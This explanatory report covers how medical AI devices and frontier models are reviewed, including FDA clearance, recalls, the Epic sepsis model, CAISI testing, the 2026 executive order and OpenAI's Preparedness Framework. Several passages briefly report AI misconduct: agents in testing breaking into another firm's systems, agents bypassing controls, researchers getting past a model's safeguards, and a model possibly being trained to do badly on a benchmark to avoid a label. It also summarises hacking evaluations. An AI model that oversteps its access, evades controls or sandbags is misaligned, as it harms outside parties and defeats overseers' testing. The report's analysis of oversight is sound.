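| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the older device, called the predicate |
| De Novo request | Low- and moderate-risk devices with nothing comparable on sale | Safety and effectiveness in their own right |
| Premarket approval | The riskiest devices, such as many implants | Safety and effectiveness, usually through clinical trials |

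To count as equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any new technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. A company with a program that finds lung nodules might run it on a few hundred stored scans that specialists have marked, and show that it finds about as many nodules as the predicate with no more false alarms. The company does not have to test the program on patients awaiting a result, or show that it helps anyone live longer.

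Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route because it is the cheapest and is open to almost all of them. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request for a device, later products of the same kind can use it as their predicate. The FDA granted such a request in 2024 for a program that helps diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Another company, Bayesian Health, applied for clearance of its own sepsis program on 6 March 2025, and the FDA found it substantially equivalent on 30 April 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026).

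A 510(k) clearance can rest on a good deal of evidence. Suchi Saria, Bayesian's founder, told MedCity News (2026) that the company had worked with the FDA for years to define sepsis, test the model in different hospitals, and study missed cases and alert fatigue, in which staff see so many alarms that they stop reacting. But the law requires much less, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. If the first device in a line was never tested on patients, every later one can be cleared as equivalent without such a test. The count in the title suggests that this is common.

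### Recalls

The FDA uses "recall" for corrections, such as software fixes, as well as withdrawals. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause, in 109 recalls, was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. The makers had not resolved 108 of the recalls, including 20 that were more than three years old.

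About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The study estimates that 3.4% of AI devices have a recall in their first year and 8.2% within five years. The first year thus accounts for about two fifths of the five-year risk, and better testing before sale might have caught the faults that appear so soon.

Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose FDA public summary reported no clinical validation, meaning a test on real patients or their records (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7, adjusted for type of company, medical specialty and year of clearance). Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with other companies. They made 53% of the devices and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push such companies to launch early.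 But a large company also has more customers to notice a fault, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. Most devices that were not recalled had probably not undergone them either, so this proves little without a comparison of the two groups. A later analysis by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a smaller difference than the earlier study, though its data are slightly older. Of the 903 devices it followed up to August 2024, 43 were recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% among devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% among those without one.

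Most of that threefold gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues accounted for other features. For a typical radiology machine with built-in AI and no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Whether the AI was built into a machine made more difference. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices with built-in AI, against 2.1% of software-only devices, though some of these recalls presumably concerned the machine and not the AI. Missing validation probably raises the risk of recall, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

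### Watching devices after the sale

In medicine, post-deployment monitoring is called post-market surveillance, and much of it depends on submitted reports. In the United States, manufacturers must report certain failures to an FDA database called MAUDE, and doctors may do so. In Europe, manufacturers publish safety notices when they correct a device. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the notices of 18 European countries for all 903 devices. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. The search relied on matching names, so it may have missed some reports, but the result suggests that devices are often recalled without any earlier public report.

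Failures of medical AI can be harder to notice and report than those of other devices. A nurse can see that a pump has stopped, but a radiologist who overlooks a tumour because an AI program did not mark it may never find out or report it. To catch the failure, the hospital would have to compare the program's marks with the patients' later diagnoses.

### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer must normally apply again before changing a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. This rule suits a pump better than software that its maker could improve every month. In 2022 Congress created an exception, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should include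 a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose the company with the lung nodule program has tested it only on scans from two brands of scanner. It might plan to retrain the program for a third brand, test it on 400 scans that were not used to develop it, and release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of the nodules with no more false alarms than before. Otherwise, customers keep the old version. If the company also wants the program to detect broken ribs, it has to apply again, because that is a new use.

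The plan is a reasonable way to handle changes after approval, which environmental impact statements have no good way to handle. It also makes the company choose a pass mark before it sees the results. But it covers only changes that the company thought of, and the company runs the tests itself. It also doesn't address changes at the hospital, such as a new mix of patients.

### Software the FDA does not review

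Much medical software never goes through this process. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which advises doctors, from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) sets out four criteria that software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision with recommendations, and let the professional review the basis for those recommendations so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

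The FDA read these criteria strictly in 2022. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, objected that some of its conditions had no basis in the law, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts. New guidance in January 2026 relaxed the rules. Software that gives one recommendation, instead of a list of options, is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA gives examples of where the line falls:

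| The FDA does not intend to enforce its rules | The FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Chooses one for back pain after an accident |

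Urgency matters because a doctor in a hurry is more likely to follow the software without checking it. Considering urgency also makes the FDA's test easier to apply than the US government's "principal basis" test for high-impact AI, since anyone can tell before launch whether a prediction concerns the next 24 hours or the next ten years. The "clinically appropriate" condition is much vaguer. Covington points out that the guidance does not define it, and whether there is only one sensible option is often what a doctor wants to know. The FDA issued the new guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

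### The Epic sepsis model

A program that sounds an alarm for sepsis counts as a device under the 2026 guidance. For years, though, hospitals used many such programs as decision support without FDA review. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, released the best known one in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

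Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the Michigan team measured 0.63. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in about 180 stays, correctly identifying 22 of the sepsis cases and missing the other 44, or two thirds.

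Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, and one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that means little to a hospital or its patients, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A follow-up described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) found that some of the data that made the model look accurate, such as tests and treatments for sepsis, entered the records only after doctors already suspected it. By then, even a correct warning is of little use.

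Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital tunes on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alarm threshold for catching that share was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could easily get far too many alarms or far too few.

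The 60% detection rate leaves out patients who already had sepsis within an hour of arriving and before their first blood count, because the model gives no usable score that early. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and if they count as missed, the model caught about 42%. No early warning system could have done much for these patients, but a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases is overestimating it.

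In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations still used the old version, compared with 95 on the new one. The FDA had never cleared the old version, so there was no clearance to withdraw, and each organisation decided for itself when to switch.

Some hospitals now test before they switch. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, ran the second version for more than five months in 2024 with the scores hidden from its doctors. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared the hidden scores with three standard definitions of sepsis, which hospitals use for research, quality reporting and public health statistics:

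| Definition | Patients with sepsis, of 198,494 visits | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research) | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 (quality reporting) | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health) | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model and the patients were the same in all three rows. A company that could choose its definition after seeing the results could report 0.94, and one required to use the public health definition would report 0.85.

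### The Swedish mammography trial

Randomised trials are the strongest kind of evidence for medical AI and among the slowest to produce. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system assigned each scan to one reader or two and helped the readers detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the main result.

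Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. But the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The group screened with AI had 12% fewer of these, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 without AI. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

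The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was no more than 20% worse than two radiologists, and 18% is just inside that limit. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening is about as safe as the standard method or better, but not that AI prevents interval cancers. AI-supported screening also takes radiologists less time.

The higher detection rate is also hard to interpret. Based on the published rates, screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If most of the 80 or so extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers would probably have fallen by much more. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening round would have found in time, and a few might never have harmed anyone. Only longer follow-up, ideally including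 deaths, can show how much the women benefited.

Even so, this trial is far better evidence than there was for the Epic model when hundreds of hospitals adopted it, because it compares outcomes for similar patients with and without the AI. The United States does not require a trial like this before a company can sell an AI device.

### An FDA for algorithms

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar regulator for AI in general in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that lawsuits and criminal law would not be enough to deal with the harms of complex algorithms, and that the United States needed a specialist agency. The agency would classify algorithms by design, complexity and potential for harm, and keep dangerous ones off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and worked. It could also require disclosure and restrict how people use an algorithm.

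Later proposals focused on the most capable models. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended at a Senate hearing that an agency be created to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. Congress has created neither, though some analysts think federal testing of new models already works like licensing.

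The FDA approves a device for a stated use, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, gives the difficulty of defining the product as one of the main reasons a simple copy of the FDA would fit such models badly. The FDA has the same problem with generative AI. As of September 2026, the agency had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist. In August it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not commit it to any policy and drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

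The paper's main idea is to examine a generative AI device roughly as medical schools and hospitals examine a doctor. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The first tests knowledge, safe behaviour and communication without patients. The second checks the device in real or realistic conditions, for example by running it in the background on current cases. This would make open-ended software much easier to assess, but only for medical work. The paper also raises the possibility of a shared file on the model underneath a device, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. So even the FDA, with decades of experience, is not considering approval of general-purpose models. An agency for AI in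 general could also approve particular uses, as the EU's list of high-risk systems tries to do, but that would not help with harms that a model can cause whatever its maker intended, such as helping someone to build a weapon.

Trials also need an agreed result to measure. In breast screening, a biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer. But sepsis has at least three standard definitions, and the same model looks better or worse depending on which one the tester uses. Agreeing on a result is often even harder outside medicine. No test shows which family most needs a flat, for example, and the housing office's caseworkers would disagree. A regulator could choose a measure, as the FDA and Bayesian worked out a definition of sepsis, but for housing that choice is largely political.

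The last objection is that approval would keep useful products from people. Bayesian waited almost 14 months for its clearance, and the Swedish trial needed almost five years from its first participant to its main result, by which time the AI system it tested was old. Such delays harm anyone the product would have helped in the meantime. But the opposite policy also harmed patients, in hospitals that relied on an alarm that missed two thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan. In its paper, the FDA considers accepting more uncertainty before the sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This approach depends on good monitoring, and the reports that Ren and colleagues searched did not mention half the recalled devices.

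The FDA clears most AI devices by comparing them with older ones, although people who ask for an FDA for AI usually have drug trials in mind. An agency that copied the device process would approve a hiring tool because it resembled an older one. Lee and colleagues suggest a better compromise, a clearance that lapses unless the maker supplies confirming data by a set date. A regulator could allow the housing office's ranking program on these terms for one year, in one district, on condition that caseworkers who cannot see the scores rank a sample of the same applicants. The provider could start selling almost at once but would lose the permission if it never produced the comparison.

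## US government testing of frontier models before release

No US agency approves general-purpose AI models the way the FDA approves medical devices. The nearest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) if their developers agree. In 2026 the White House added its own arrangement, and it is unclear whether a company can still refuse.

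### What the centre does

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. By then it had finished more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models not yet available to the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also cover testing after release.

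Developers often give government testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and people keep finding ways around them. Testing this version gives a better idea of the worst case, because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can presumably use material they could not send to a company.

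The evaluations concern national security, mainly whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons, such as biological ones. According to CAISI, its tasks also include comparing American models with those of adversaries, tracking how widely people adopt foreign AI systems, and looking for foreign influence in those systems.

CAISI cannot block a model's release. NIST mentions "voluntary product improvements" as one outcome of the agreements, so a worrying test result changes a model only if the company decides to act on it.

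### A published test of hacking ability

On 23 July, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It covers only the model's hacking ability. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. Publishing the weights lets anyone run a copy and cannot be undone.

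The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into an attack, first by making the program crash, then by reading and changing its memory, and finally by running code of the attacker's choice, which lets the attacker take over. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model that had been the best openly available one for hacking a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

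The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average, Kimi K3 to step 17 and the leading US models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven.

Ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 30% would still succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time, so Kimi K3's true rate could be well above 10%. Luck is much less likely to explain the gap between Kimi K3 and the best models.

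The two institutes put models on one scale using a method inspired by exam scoring, in which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain than the others' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because nobody defends it, the attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the final goal. The institutes still conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The American models ran with their safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures ability. A criminal who cannot get around safeguards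 may find a weaker model more useful if the stronger one refuses to help.

An impact assessment would also estimate how many firms have networks that weak and what an attack would cost their customers. It would also need a baseline, such as how far a moderately skilled attacker gets in the same network without AI. The published report compares Kimi K3 with other models, and its only figure for human performance is the expert's 20 hours.

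### Harms outside the tests

The centre's evaluations leave out most of the harms covered by the assessments that Canada, Amsterdam and the EU require or have tried. If the housing office used a frontier model to rank applicants, a hacking test would not show whether the model ranked single parents too low. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

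This narrow scope is defensible. Whether a model produces unfair rankings depends on who uses it and for what, which nobody knows before release, while a model that can break into networks can do so for any user. But someone else then has to look for social harms, and the US rules for high-impact AI cover only federal agencies' own systems, not a private landlord's use of the same model.

Testers also have trouble with agents, programs that act for a user over many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking will miss a serious mistake the agent made at an earlier step.

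### The June executive order

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That announcement set off the year's policy changes, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

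Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models qualify.

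Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer find out whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Early access is meant to let banks, hospitals and utilities fix their software before attackers have the same tool.

The order provides for access up to 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners, which press reports usually describe as up to 30 days before release. The public may get the model later than the partners do, and the order does not limit how much later. The order is also narrower than CAISI's work. It would not cover a model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon but hacked poorly.

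Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes this as a rejection of an FDA for AI, but points out that the same section creates a government benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

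Thirty days is probably enough for tests like the ones on Kimi K3, which the institutes reported on a week after its release. CAISI (2026) finished its fuller assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days. But thirty days is far too short to find harms that show up only after thousands of people have used a model. The order also has no rule for disagreements between the testers and the developer.

### Nineteen days without Fable

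Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public and shared it with selected partners. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to everyone. The America First Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the administration, describes Fable as a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research.

Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to describe security flaws when they pointed it at websites. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* calls this a narrow weakness and reports the view of Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity firm, that such information helps defenders far more than attackers. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export restrictions in a letter to Anthropic.

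The directive required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The company could not reliably identify them, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

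Export controls exist mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology from going abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", where a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls this a strained fit for a chatbot. A model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls has said that potential access does not count as releasing technology. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the bureau rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have added model weights.

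The legal weakness may not have mattered much. A company that disputes such a directive has to obey it while a court considers the case, and Anthropic had its product back in less than three weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects more to how the government reached its decision, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The order's benchmark could not have helped, since officials had until August to create it. The directive was closer to a recall than to an assessment before release, and without published rules, other developers cannot tell what to fix.

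### OpenAI waits for permission

On 26 June, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but did not release them publicly. It said it was starting with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

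RANE writes that the federal government vetted the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government that they were participating. The difference matters for determining who was in charge of the launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release by OpenAI.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and the White House said it was talking to "many more" companies. The White House would not publish the text. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official argued that the White House does not have to share a document widely just because it is not secret. The framework covers confidentiality, the security of the models while the government holds them, and trade secrets. It is unclear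 who the trusted partners will be and whether they can include foreign governments, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the White House's 4 August meetings with industry. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". During the review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release.

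Early versions of a model can differ a good deal from the final one, so testing a late version makes the results more relevant. But by then the company has finished nearly all its work and has a launch date in mind. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects become clearer as the technology becomes harder to change.

The framework excludes open models, which nobody can withdraw once their weights are published. If a dangerous model is released this way, a directive like the one to Anthropic comes too late. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He is right, because the framework relies on companies that want good relations with the US government. That doesn't explain why it also excludes open models built in the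 United States.

A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and The Information found in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

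### The case for secrecy and the case against

The case for keeping the benchmark secret is strong, because its tasks may describe real weaknesses in software, and a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them to avoid the label. The case for keeping the framework secret is much weaker, because an attacker would learn nothing from rules about confidentiality and deadlines.

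Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* criticizes officials for developing the framework without published criteria or defined timelines. Officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a screening threshold, which might, for example, cover any model that completes a 32-step network attack in half its attempts. CAISI has already shown this is possible, because its report on Kimi K3 gives scores, sample sizes and limits without revealing any tasks.

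Critics also want someone outside the NSA to check its judgements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch an error. It proposes that the checking be done by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. It also asks NIST to publish what qualifies a firm as a trusted partner. This step would be hard to fit into a 30-day review, though the centres could check the benchmark itself in advance.

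A second article, Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permitting, which use some mix of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts or journalists can later examine. This description is rather generous to environmental law after *Seven County*, but opponents can still read even a short environmental statement.

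The public now learns less from CAISI than it used to. In the second week of June the White House issued a directive curbing the centre, amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models, came out after the directive. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

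The centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the head of NIST is its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more attention and money, and others fear that the White House will soften findings the industry dislikes. In October, with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, the centre released ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents bypass controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

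### Why the terms are voluntary

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that supports voluntary testing, argued in May that companies could share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release without a new law. It also warned that a later administration would use any compulsory checkpoint as a political tool. The America First Policy Institute, another supporter, says that companies were already giving trusted defenders early access and that the order only makes this standard.

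Calling the framework voluntary also kept it out of court. Just Security explains that the president could not have imposed compulsory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

### Is it licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the law and national security site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. People on the right have said the same. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its writer predicted this when Trump signed the order and felt vindicated by the end of June.

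In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one. The government sets a standard, chooses who gets early access, and decides when the public can have a model. OpenAI accepted a delay two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries about power without rules. He imagines the White House secretly giving one political party trusted-partner status before an election and refusing it to the other.

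The order's disclaimer states only that nothing in Section 3 authorises licensing. It does not limit the government's other powers, and Section 5 expressly preserves the authority that agencies have under existing law. Under Section 5, the order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The export directive contradicted the spirit of the order, and Conner calls it a stark contradiction of the disclaimer, but a company could not have used the disclaimer to challenge it.

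| Feature | FDA approval of a medical device | Frontier models, June to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Any company selling a device that carries real risk | Nobody on paper, though OpenAI waited for it |
| Standard | Public criteria | A secret benchmark of hacking ability |
| Who decides | FDA reviewers | The NSA director says which models are covered, and various officials review them |
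| Going ahead without permission | Illegal | The order sets no penalty, but Commerce has used export controls |
| Protection once approved | The company may sell the device under known rules | None that anyone has published |

On this evidence, government oversight in the summer of 2026 worked like licensing for the two companies involved. The government asked OpenAI to hold back a finished product, and OpenAI complied, releasing it widely only after official approval. The evidence for a permanent system is weaker. Conner writes that the administration punishes companies that do not comply with its requests, but the accounts of 12 June describe a reaction to a newly found weakness, and Anthropic had been under a testing agreement since 2024. No developer is known to have refused a request outright, so it is unknown how the government would respond to a refusal.

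The present arrangement may be worse for a developer than an ordinary licence. A licensed company knows what it had to prove and can rely on the decision, whereas Anthropic could have passed every test CAISI runs and still received the same letter.

Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. The Atlantic Council would start with executive measures, because they are quick, and follow them with a law that also binds the next administration. Either would be an improvement. The power to stop a dangerous model seems worth having, and the government has now shown that it will act even without clear authority.

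### The British agreements

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million, but Britain has no major AI developer, so the institute depends on access to other countries' models.

In September 2026 the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. That month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reported that in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the others. He said he was confident the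 testing would continue, but that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

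## OpenAI in 2026: a shelved model and a break-in during testing

Governments can test a frontier model and sometimes delay it, but the company that built it usually decides whether to release it. The largest developers have published the rules they follow, called safety frameworks. Two events in 2026 show how OpenAI's rules work in practice. In July, agents it was testing broke into another firm's systems, and in September it cancelled a model because of the company's own test results.

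### How test results become a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to harm on that scale and sets two thresholds for each:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human help |
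| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Improving AI itself | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research completely |

A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had worked out which safeguards would be enough.

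Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests with warning levels set in advance. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, as CAISI's testers often do. They treat the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to use it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. If it has crossed one, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, and how much risk remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or adding to them. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice.

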